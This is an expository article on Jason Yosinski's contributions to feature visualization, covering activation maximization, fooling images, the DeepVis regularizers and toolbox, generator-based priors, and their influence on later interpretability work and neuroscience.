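# Jason Yosinski's influence on feature visualization and mechanistic interpretability

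## Images that excite a neuron, and the 2015 Deep Visualization paper

Feature visualization is a set of methods for making images that show what a given part of a neural network responds to. Jason Yosinski, a machine learning researcher, worked on these methods between 2014 and 2017 with Anh Nguyen, Jeff Clune and others, at first as a doctoral student at Cornell University. He later helped start Uber's AI lab and now works at OpenAI on understanding and controlling large neural networks.

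Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior from its internal parts and the connections between them. To do this, they need to find out what each part detects, and feature visualization is one way to do that.

An image network consists of layers of small computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights set during training, adds up the results, and outputs a number called its activation for that image. The networks in this section are convolutional, meaning they apply the same detector at every position of the image. Each detector is called a channel, and it produces a small map of activations. Most of the experiments below use AlexNet, a 2012 network whose fifth convolutional layer (conv5) has 256 channels, each with a 13×13 map. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and reading them one by one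 explains very little.

Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem with brains. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Researchers can study an artificial unit in a similar way, by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping the ones that activate the unit most. But as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out in their 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, if a unit fires for a photo of a bird on a branch, you can't tell from the photo whether it is responding to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not contain a picture that would settle the question.

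### Activation maximization

The alternative is to build the image from scratch. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed this as an optimization problem and named it activation maximization. Hold the network's weights θ fixed, and look for the image

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the activation of the chosen unit and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The limit ρ matters because, for many units, turning up the contrast of any mildly exciting image would otherwise raise the activation without end.

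The search uses the gradient, which lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights during training, can compute this gradient too. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, changed the pixel values slightly in the direction of the gradient, rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeated these steps until the activation was barely rising.

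The team's networks were small and learned from 28×28 images of handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they tried nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image and could have had many peaks. They acknowledged that they might have been lucky or that the result might be specific to these networks.

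Plain gradient ascent mostly produces noise on large networks trained on photographs. An AlexNet input has 227×227 pixels in three colors, or 154,587 numbers, and almost all of them have some effect on the activation. Suppose that changing one number by one brightness level moves the activation by a thousandth on average (an invented figure). Changing every number by one level, each in the direction that raises the activation, then raises it by about 155 without adding any object to the picture. This works as long as the network behaves roughly linearly over small changes, which is how Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained such images in 2014. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, and plain gradient ascent does nothing to keep the image among them. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show a typical result, a square of high-frequency static that CaffeNet,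 a close copy of AlexNet, classifies as a bell pepper.

### The fooling paper

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how far this failure goes, though they had started out hoping to produce recognizable images. They used AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and LeNet, a smaller network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

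The team made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which used no gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found for each class, picks one of them at random, mutates it, and runs the result through the network. The mutant replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. The team encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel as separate numbers, which mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes a pixel's position and returns its color. CPPN images tend to have symmetry and repetition, and people had already used CPPNs on the website Picbreeder to evolve pictures that both humans and AlexNet could recognize.

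Each score is a confidence, the probability that the network's final step assigns to a class. On the digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it produced images for 45 classes at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. As a third method, Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's class outputs, following 2013 work by Karen Simonyan and colleagues, and got mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99%. Evolution does not use the gradient, so gradient ascent alone cannot explain why unrecognizable images get high confidence.

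The team added a class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved new images against it. This made no difference for the digits, even after 15 rounds, but for ImageNet the median confidence of CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that gain came from the network learning to recognize their style, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the fooling class.

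Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, which only requires dividing the space of images among the classes. The region assigned to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish, and an image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, gets high confidence whatever it looks like. A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when the image was improbable, but in 2014 no such model scaled to ImageNet.

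A very high activation does not guarantee that an image shows what a unit responds to in real photographs. But the images were not arbitrary. The evolved "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune erased some of the repeated elements by hand, the confidence in many images dropped a little, which suggested to them that the networks had learned small and medium-sized parts more than whole objects. Some images also received the same label from other networks. A second ImageNet network with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top label to an average of 64.4% of the images evolved against the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%, still far above chance with 1,000 classes. The researchers therefore proposed their evolutionary method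 as a visualization tool.

### The DeepVis paper and its regularizers

Half a year later, Yosinski, Clune and Nguyen returned to gradient ascent with Thomas Fuchs of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Hod Lipson of Cornell. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (DeepVis), they asked whether the method could produce useful images after all. They posted the paper on 22 June 2015, the same month Google published its own optimized images in its "Inceptionism" post, and presented it at a workshop in Lille in July.

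Their answer was regularization: a penalty or operation that keeps the optimized image from filling with unnatural patterns. With a penalty R, the search becomes

x* = arg max (a(x) − R(x))

where a is the activation of the chosen unit. In practice the authors replaced the penalty with an operation r, which takes an image and returns a slightly more regular version of it, and applied it after every gradient step:

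x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient and η is the step size. The second form is more flexible because r can do things that are not the gradient of any penalty, such as setting chosen pixels to exactly zero. Pixel values are differences from the average ImageNet image, so zero means the average value, not black. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the update as r(x) + η ∂a/∂x, which leaves the newest gradient step unregularized until the next iteration.

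The DeepVis paper combines four such operations. L2 decay, which Simonyan and colleagues had already used, multiplies every pixel by (1 − θ_decay) to stop a few extreme values from dominating the image. The paper added the other three, although Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had used a penalty with an effect much like blurring in 2014 to reconstruct images from a whole layer's activations.

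Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, which removes fine, high-frequency patterns. In a supplement, Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative hypothesis for why the gradient contains too much of this fine detail. Natural photographs contain more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so the first-layer filters for coarse edges have much higher average activations: 90 for the five coarsest against 5.4 for the five finest. For a second-layer unit to use both, its weights from the fine filters probably have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights on the way down to the pixels, which would amplify fine detail in the gradient. Blurring takes more computation than the other operations, so they apply it only every few steps.

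Decay and blur still leave a faint pattern everywhere, because almost every pixel can contribute a little to the activation. Clipping removes it. Clipping by norm computes the size of each pixel across its three colors and sets those below a chosen percentile, θ_n_pct, to zero. Clipping by contribution ranks pixels by how much the activation would change if each were set to zero, and zeroes those below the percentile θ_c_pct. Measuring these changes exactly would take one run of the network per pixel, more than 51,000 runs for every step, so Yosinski and his coauthors approximate them by multiplying each pixel value by its gradient, adding up the three colors and taking the absolute value.

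Each operation helps somewhat alone, but too much of any one can spoil the image or stop the optimization from working. The team tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images, and kept four that complemented each other.

| Setting | Decay | Blur width | Blur every (steps) | Norm percentile | Contribution percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
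| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

The first setting produces a sparse set of important regions, the second fine patterns, and the third coarse, smooth ones. Yosinski and colleagues judged the third the best single choice and used it for most of the images in the paper.

Here is how the third setting updates one color value of a pixel, using invented numbers for the pixel values, gradient and step size. Suppose the value is 40, the gradient is 0.02, and the step size is 100. The gradient step raises the value to 40 + 100 × 0.02 = 42, and decay multiplies that by 0.9999, giving 41.9958. Nothing is clipped, because both clipping percentiles are zero. Three steps out of four end there, but every fourth step also blurs the image, replacing the value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. If the blur width is the standard deviation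 of the Gaussian in pixels, the pixel's own weight is about 0.16 and its neighbors' weights total about 0.84. If the neighbors average 10, the pixel is an isolated bright spot, and blurring lowers it to 0.16 × 42 + 0.84 × 10, or about 15. If they average 40, the pixel is part of a broad bright patch, and blurring lowers it only to about 40.

Decay has very little effect here, because a thousand steps of it would shrink a pixel by less than 10%. The setting behind most of the published images also used neither kind of clipping, so it relied almost entirely on blur.

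Yosinski and his coauthors judged that in nearly every case one can guess the class from a set of these images. They did not test this on other viewers, and they picked the examples in the main figures by hand. However, they also printed one image for every channel of all five convolutional layers and put nine for every unit of the network online, so anyone could look for failures.

### The toolbox, and what its users could see

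With the paper came an open-source program, the DeepVis toolbox. Yosinski, in *Jason Yosinski CV*, lists it as work from two stays at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015. The program runs a network on a webcam feed or an image file and shows several panels at once:

- The input itself.
- Every activation in the selected layer. For conv5 this is a 16×16 grid of small gray maps, one per channel, each with the same spatial layout as the input.
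- The selected channel's map, enlarged.
- A deconvolution of the input, a method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus that traces an activation back through the network and highlights the parts of the picture responsible for it.
- Nine optimized images for the selected channel, from regularized gradient ascent.
- The nine patches from the training photographs that activate the channel most.
- Deconvolutions of those nine patches.

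The first four panels run live, while the last three show stored images because computing them takes far too long. According to the program's documentation, which a software index reprints as Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox* (2015), searching 1.3 million training images for every unit's top nine patches takes 40 hours. Users could easily get the live panels for any network built with Caffe, a popular software package at the time, but they had to compute the stored images themselves. According to the index, 3,975 GitHub users bookmarked the code, which is evidence of wide attention, though not of use.

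Unlike still images, the live panels let a user move in front of the camera, cover an object or bring in a new one, and watch which maps changed. Yosinski and colleagues used them to find that channel 151 of conv5 responds to faces. ImageNet has no face class, but many of its photographs contain faces, and a face is useful partial evidence for other classes. The top nine patches for this channel are all human faces, but the channel also fired for a cat and for lions, and it kept firing as scale, pose, lighting and background changed. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had reported something similar in 2014, when they found that networks trained only to classify scenes had developed detectors for objects.

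Channel 2 of the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also fired on flowers when a flowered blanket was in view. Its top nine patches contain no flowers, so someone who looked only at those would have missed this second response, which the optimized images partly show. This is the paper's clearest example of why Yosinski and his coauthors wanted several views of a unit side by side.

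The webcam also showed that the network's last three layers were sensitive to small changes in the input. When the’camera was pointed at an ordinary room, the class probabilities jumped about, often because of camera noise alone. Most household objects belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so the probabilities would be expected to stay low and steady. The earlier layers were much less sensitive.

"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" concluded from both tools that representations in the later convolutional layers are "somewhat local". In a fully distributed code, "face" would correspond to a pattern across many channels, and a single channel would mean little alone. The paper reported individual channels in conv4 and conv5 for faces, wheels, text, flowers and fruit. It added that not all features match a natural part of an object, so the network may divide up the world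 differently than people would expect, and it called for further study of whether features sit in one channel or spread over several. This caution was right, because a channel that fires for faces carries information about faces, but other channels may carry it too. Neither tool could show whether the network depends on that channel when it classifies a picture.

Yosinski and colleagues also suggested that the attempts of 2013 and 2014 had failed because their priors, the built-in assumptions about what images look like, "may simply have been too weak". Many researchers had taken those failures as a sign that classifiers keep only what separates one class from another. A network might identify a jaguar by its spots and never learn that it has four legs, in which case even a careful method could not recover a whole jaguar from it. As evidence for their explanation, Yosinski and colleagues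 pointed to their images of beetles, whose structure is coherent over more than 100 pixels. Blur and decay contain no information about beetles, so that structure must come from the network's weights.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't extend to whole objects. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues judged that such hand-designed priors match only the local statistics of photographs, and that an image for "bell pepper" often shows scattered pieces of several peppers. The network may never have learned the whole pepper, or the scattering may be a side effect of changing pixels one by one, since adding another shiny green patch easily raises the activation. The DeepVis paper had already suggested replacing the blur with a model of p(x) learned from real images, which might distinguish between these explanations. Yosinski and his coauthors began publishing such experiments in 2016.

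## Image generators and neurons with several preferred images, 2016 to 2017

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several different-looking kinds of input, and called each kind a facet. One of their examples was a face detector from the DeepVis paper that also fired for lions. Similarly, a bell pepper detector has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut open. Activation maximization does not specify which kind to draw, so one part of the image may turn into a piece of a red pepper while another turns into a piece of a green one. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the scattered fragments in earlier images.

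Nguyen is the first author of this paper and of two papers on image generators from the same year, and Yosinski coauthored all three. They published no breakdown of who did what. The recorded credits are mostly for materials, such as the network used in this paper, a copy of CaffeNet with weights from the DeepVis paper.

### Starting from an average photograph

Donglai Wei and colleagues had managed in 2015 to draw two facets of a class unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune wanted a systematic method, and theirs mainly changes the image from which the optimization starts:

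1. Collect images that excite the unit. For a class unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches that activate it most, out of 50,000 images not used in training.
2. Run each image through the network and record its activations in a high layer. For class units this is fc7, the second-to-last layer, which gives 4,096 numbers per image.
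3. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then use t-SNE, which places images with similar lists near each other on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of the ten blurry averages instead of from random pixels.

They used total variation and jitter as regularizers. Total variation is a smoothing penalty that keeps edges sharper than Gaussian blur does. Jitter, which came from Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google, shifts the image randomly between steps.

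For "movie theater", the method produced rows of seats as well as the building's facade by day and by night. Colors were more natural than in earlier work, and fewer images broke up into fragments. Some images for "grocery store" show rows of produce, and for two of these the network's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. The researchers set the number of facets to ten by hand, so that number is not a finding.

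Nguyen and colleagues took the more coherent images as evidence that classifiers learn the global structure of objects, contrary to what people had concluded from fooling images. But an average photograph already contains a rough layout, so some of that structure came from the starting image. The team investigated this by starting from blends of two photographs. The optimization usually settled on one facet or the other and changed details such as the number of ostriches. A stuffed pepper turned into a whole one, and optimizing for one hidden unit produced a yellow dog whether it started from a photocopier or a truck. The starting image therefore influences the result but doesn't fully determine it.

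In the first two layers, the facets of a unit looked much the same. From the third layer up they differed in rotation, pose and color, and in still higher layers they differed in the number and type of objects. One unit in fc6, the layer below fc7, produced what looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, and the authors suggested calling it a "something underwater" neuron. They could not tell whether the unit combines these things or the clustering had failed to separate them, and two other visualization methods did not settle the question. If the unit does combine them, it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, only if being underwater does not count as a relation.

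### Searching a generator's input code

The earlier methods all optimized pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead optimized the input to an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Using a generator this way, as a "generator prior", limits the search to images that the generator can produce.

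Two of the coauthors, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, had already trained and released suitable generators for *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). They ran photographs through CaffeNet as far as layer fc6, recorded the 4,096 activations there, and trained the generator to reproduce each photograph from them. The output had to match the photograph in its pixels and in its activations in a middle layer of CaffeNet. They also trained the generator against a discriminator, a network that learned at the same time to tell generated images from real ones.

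To visualize a unit, the team looked for the code

y* = arg max (a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖)

where G(y) is the image that the generator draws from code y, a is the activation of the chosen unit, and λ is 0.005. Each step passes the code through the generator, passes the resulting image through the target network, and sends the gradient back through both networks to the code. Only the code changes. The team also kept every number in it between zero and three standard deviations of its values on real images, which made the pictures considerably better.

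The code has 4,096 numbers, about 38 times fewer than the 154,587 in an input image. Wang and Ponce (2026) studied monkey vision with the same generator in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, and put the number of directions that matter at only about 500. The generator can therefore draw only a very small fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Changing one number in the code also alters many pixels together, which makes scattered fragments less likely.

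Generators trained to invert convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those trained to invert fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suspected this was because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region of the image, so the optimization has to set every region separately without information about the whole.

They then tried the fc6 generator on units and networks that it was not trained for:

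- **Hidden units of CaffeNet.** The images often agreed with those from multifaceted feature visualization and had more realistic colors and textures. Faces of people and animals came out badly.
- **A network trained to classify 205 kinds of scenes.** It has the AlexNet design, and the images were about as good as for CaffeNet. For hidden units, they fitted the labels that people had given to the same units in Bolei Zhou's 2014 study. They also showed that a unit for television screens responds to people on television.
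- **GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet.** Quality fell as the design became less like CaffeNet. The greater depth of these networks may also have weakened the gradient.
- **A network that classifies actions in videos.** Synthesized videos had no continuity from frame to frame. The team therefore shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's decisions barely changed.

### What comes from the neuron and what from the generator

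The content of a realistic image may come from the generator rather than the neuron, a concern the 2017 Distill article also raised. Unlike blur, a generator trained on 1.3 million photographs contains a great deal of information about objects. The team had also chosen the settings that gave the best-looking images, and had found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

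Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by keeping the original generator and training three new networks, each on the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus an altered copy of every class. They altered the copies by shuffling the quarters of each photograph for the first network, swapping the color channels for the second, and blurring the photographs for the third. Images generated for the ordinary classes' units mostly showed whole, sharp, naturally colored objects, while those for the altered classes' units showed cut-up, miscolored or washed-out ones. The generator can evidently produce unnatural images when the target unit responds to them.

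Another experiment examined why some generated images show a patch of fur instead of a whole dog. The researchers took five classes with this problem, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into new classes, and retrained the network. Images generated for the new classes then showed whole buses and standing cats. Standard views are rare in most of the original classes (2% for school buses, against 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch), which would explain the patches of texture. The share of standard views doesn't fully predict the result, since cups failed with 18% and joysticks succeeded with 19%. The team also found that networks trained on only a tenth or a quarter of the photographs gave worse images than a fully trained one, which suggests that image quality doesn't depend on the generator alone.

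These tests rule out the extreme version of the objection, in which the generator draws the same attractive object whatever the unit responds to. They don't show that an ordinary unit responds to whole objects. The network with shuffled quarters had to learn how the parts of a pepper fit together, because whole and cut-up peppers were separate classes. A normal classifier doesn't have to learn this, and if it responds only to shiny green skin, the generator may draw the rest of the pepper anyway.

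Backgrounds raise the same problem. The paper argued that if a synthesized image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass whether or not the unit responds to it. Finding out requires going back to real photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did in a case described in their 2019 survey. They optimized images so that a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch. The network still described a bird, which confirmed what the synthesized images had suggested, that it could produce the caption without seeing one.

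The survey concedes that a powerful prior carries a higher risk of misleading images, and that it can be unclear whether a feature comes from the prior, the target network or both. In reply, the authors could only point to the variety of unnatural images their generator had produced.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The generator's images were realistic but too similar to each other. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting codes all led to a close-up of a flower against green, much like the nine photographs that activate the unit most. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to make the images more varied. The paper has five authors, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, with Yosinski listed last. According to a footnote, most of the work took place at Geometric Intelligence, a startup where Yosinski worked at the time and which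 Uber bought to create its AI lab.

The method returns to p(x), the probability of the image itself, which the fooling paper had wanted in 2014. Instead of finding the single image with the highest activation, it samples images in proportion to their probability given a class c. That probability is proportional to p(x) p(c|x), so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient has one part for each factor. Adding random noise gives the update

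x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The first added term, the prior, moves the image toward a more typical photograph of any kind. The second, the condition, moves it toward images that the classifier assigns to class c. The third, Gaussian noise, keeps the search moving between different images. Earlier methods are special cases. Plain gradient ascent sets ε₁ and ε₃ to zero, and L2 decay amounts to a prior in which pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image.

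The condition comes from the classifier, but nobody can write down p(x) for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used a result that Guillaume Alain and Bengio had published in 2014. A denoising autoencoder is a network trained to take an image with added noise and return the clean one. If the noise has variance σ² and R(x) is the network's output, then for small σ

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The best guess at the clean image lies in the direction where images are more probable, so the correction R(x) − x points along the gradient. For example, suppose the clean image is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the exact gradient is −x. The best denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²), which is 1.9802 when σ = 0.1 and x = 2. The correction is −0.0198, and dividing it by σ² = 0.01 gives −1.98, close to the exact value of −2.

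When the team applied this to pixels, the images turned blurry and changed very slowly, so they ran the same update on the generator's code h, where the prior term becomes ε₁(R(h) − h). A separate denoiser for codes helped little. They got the best results by reusing the generator and CaffeNet. The generator produces an image from the code, CaffeNet turns the image back into a code, and the difference between the two codes serves as the correction.

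This version departs from the theory. The authors trained it without noise, and they set ε₃ to 10⁻¹⁷ because larger values made the images worse. The results are therefore hard to call faithful samples from any distribution. The prior term still mattered. With ε₁ at zero, the process kept producing nearly the same planetarium, while with ε₁ at 10⁻⁵ it moved from one planetarium to another.

Google's Inception network, used to check image quality, assigned the intended class to 59.6% of the generated images and the correct class to 76.1% of real photographs. When the generated images were resized to 128×128 pixels, it assigned the intended class to 54.8%, compared with 10.1% for the best previous generator for all ImageNet classes. By one measure, the two generators' images were about equally varied within each class, and both sets were less varied than real photographs.

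The method also works for hidden units. For channel 196 of AlexNet's conv5, a known face detector, it produced human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. "Plug and play" means that the condition can be swapped without retraining the generator. With a captioning network in place of the classifier, the system generated images from written descriptions. Some were reasonable, but others were unrecognizable and still scored highly, so the generator had not eliminated fooling images.

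### Monkey neurons

Neuroscientists cannot compute a gradient through a living brain, but they can still search for input codes that make a generator produce images a neuron responds to strongly. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in monkeys with a genetic algorithm in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They showed a monkey 40 generated images for a tenth of a second each and counted the spikes of a neuron in inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. They then kept the codes of the ten images with the strongest responses, made 30 new codes by mutation and recombination, and repeated the cycle for up to 250 generations.

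In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the generated images changed significantly, almost always increasing. In 25 experiments, the responses to the best generated image and the best natural image differed significantly, and in 24 of those the response to the generated image was stronger. One neuron responded most to photographs of an animal caretaker wearing a mask and gown, and the images evolved for that neuron somewhat resembled the caretaker.

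Ponce and colleagues credit Dosovitskiy and Brox with the generator, and cite the 2016 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and others for using it to activate artificial units. They named their method XDREAM, for "extending DeepDream", after Google's work. According to the 2019 survey, another team used the Plug and Play generator on monkey neurons and obtained images of eyes from neurons that respond to faces.

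Wang and Ponce later directly tested the objection about priors, citing the 2016 experiments with cut-up and recolored images. They ran the search for each recording site with two generators: the fc6 generator, whose images look like textures, and BigGAN, which draws photorealistic objects. Features that appear in both results probably reflect the neuron, while features that appear in only one probably come from that generator. For one site in inferotemporal cortex, the fc6 generator produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass. The bird's neck had the same curve, and both images activated the site about equally strongly. A researcher using only BigGAN might have reported a neuron that detects birds. Across all sites, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than mismatched pairs (0.414 against 0.397 on a similarity score).

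The share of successful searches also depended on the generator and the brain area:

| Area | fc6 generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early vision) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The more realistic generator was thus useless for V1. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators in such experiments and suggest trying diffusion models next.

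### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Like the Plug and Play method, it uses a denoiser to find how to change an image to make it more probable. Both build on older mathematics, so the similarity is not evidence that Plug and Play influenced diffusion models.

*DEXTER* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to visualize units in image classifiers. It holds both networks fixed and searches for the words of a prompt from which Stable Diffusion generates an image that activates the chosen unit. This has the same structure as the 2016 search, with a prompt in place of the code, but the similarity does not establish where the idea came from. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the DeepVis paper for activation maximization and criticizes DEXTER and a similar method, DiffExplainer, on the grounds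 that a prompt cannot carry all the visual information in an image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies gradient ascent to a diffusion model's own features.

Papers that take other approaches also cite the 2016 papers. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, cite all three and the fooling paper, but instead of using a generator, they require the image's internal activations to match the distribution found in real photographs. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), on producing images from classifiers, cites the first generator paper and the DeepVis paper.

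Even with a diffusion model, an image can still activate a unit strongly without being recognizable. *LINE* (2026) uses no gradients. It searches for a concept in words, draws it with an image generator, and scores it by the unit's activation. Its images often activate units less than DiffExplainer's do. The paper attributes this to gradient-based methods exploiting patterns that raise the activation but look like noise to a person.

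## What the 2017 Feature Visualization article and the Activation Atlas took from this work

While Yosinski and his coauthors were finishing the DeepVis paper, Alexander Mordvintsev was working on much the same problem at Google's Zurich office. His team kept spam and pornography out of search results, and he studied neural networks as a side project. In *DeepDream*, Arthur I. Miller dates the decisive night of coding to 18 May 2015. But *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) includes some of the first results, one of them dated 16 May, so the work probably began a little earlier.

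Google published the method in a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), *Inceptionism*. Google's site now dates the post 18 June, while a copy from the same week, Bibliobytes' *Google Builds "Hallucinating" Neural Network* (2015), gives 17 June. Yosinski and colleagues posted the DeepVis paper on 22 June and did not cite the post. Four or five days was too little time for the post to have prompted the paper, which reports 300 tested combinations of settings and nine images for every unit of a network. The two groups shared a source. Miller traces Mordvintsev's approach to papers by an Oxford team that reconstructed pictures from a network's hidden layers, which fits the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi, and the DeepVis paper also builds on that work.

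The post begins with activation maximization for classes such as "banana", using a prior that keeps neighboring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. Images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, which suggested that the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without one. Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised that a network trained only to tell images apart contains much of the information needed to generate them. Yosinski and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their images of beetles.

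The post's other method became known as DeepDream. It starts from any photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. It does this by changing the image to maximize the sum of the layer's squared activations. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a channel with activation 5 contributes five times as much to the image's update as an equally sensitive channel with activation 1. A cloud that faintly resembles a bird therefore comes to look more and more like one. Many of the images filled with dogs, because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released example code in *DeepDream* on 1 July.

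### The method of the 2017 article

Chris Olah, who was an intern at the time of the Inceptionism post, wrote most of *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). It appeared in Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams, and applied activation maximization to every channel of GoogLeNet.

The article arranges earlier methods on a spectrum by how strongly they restrict the image. At one end is unrestricted optimization, and at the other a search through real photographs. Three families of methods lie between them:

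- **Frequency penalization** suppresses fine detail, for example by blurring the image after each step. It also weakens real edges.
- **Transformation robustness** shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A noise pattern that works only at one exact position then stops paying off.
- **Learned priors** restrict the search with a model of real images, such as a generator.

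Olah and his coauthors used the second family for most of their images. At each step they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also changed how the optimization represents the image, which they considered their main technical contribution.

An image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The article's method stores the image as a list z with an entry for each wave, scaled so that a typical photograph has equal energy at every frequency:

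x = F⁻¹(S z)

Here S weakens the fine waves and F⁻¹ adds all the waves up into pixels. The optimization changes z instead of the pixels.

Suppose that S multiplies a wave of frequency f by 1/f, a common approximation for photographs. By the chain rule, the gradient for z contains one factor of 1/f, and converting the change in z back into pixels adds another. If two waves would raise the activation equally fast in pixel terms, then under plain gradient ascent a wave with 50 cycles across the image grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. Olah and his coauthors made the article's images with Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes across the entries of z, which would bring the ratio closer to 50. They also removed the correlation between colors, which they measured in the training photographs.

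Optimization researchers call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. It only makes fine detail form more slowly, whereas blur removes detail that has already formed, whether or not it is genuine. Preconditioning also does not change which images have the highest activation. The authors could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Images from ordinary ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that ordinary ascent is just very slow. But with all other regularizers off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise.

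The 2017 article also explains the noise differently from the DeepVis paper, which had tentatively attributed it to large weights on the filters for fine edges. The article points to layers that skip positions or keep only the largest value in each neighborhood, which add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back through them. The two explanations are compatible, and neither group thought its own was complete.

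### The diversity term

Optimization usually gives one picture per unit, which may show only one "facet" of what the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune addressed this by starting from averages of clustered photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later took a different approach, optimizing several images at once with an objective that favors differences among them.

They measure the difference with a tool from artistic style transfer, the Gram matrix. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, it adds up the product of their activations over all positions:

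G_ij = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

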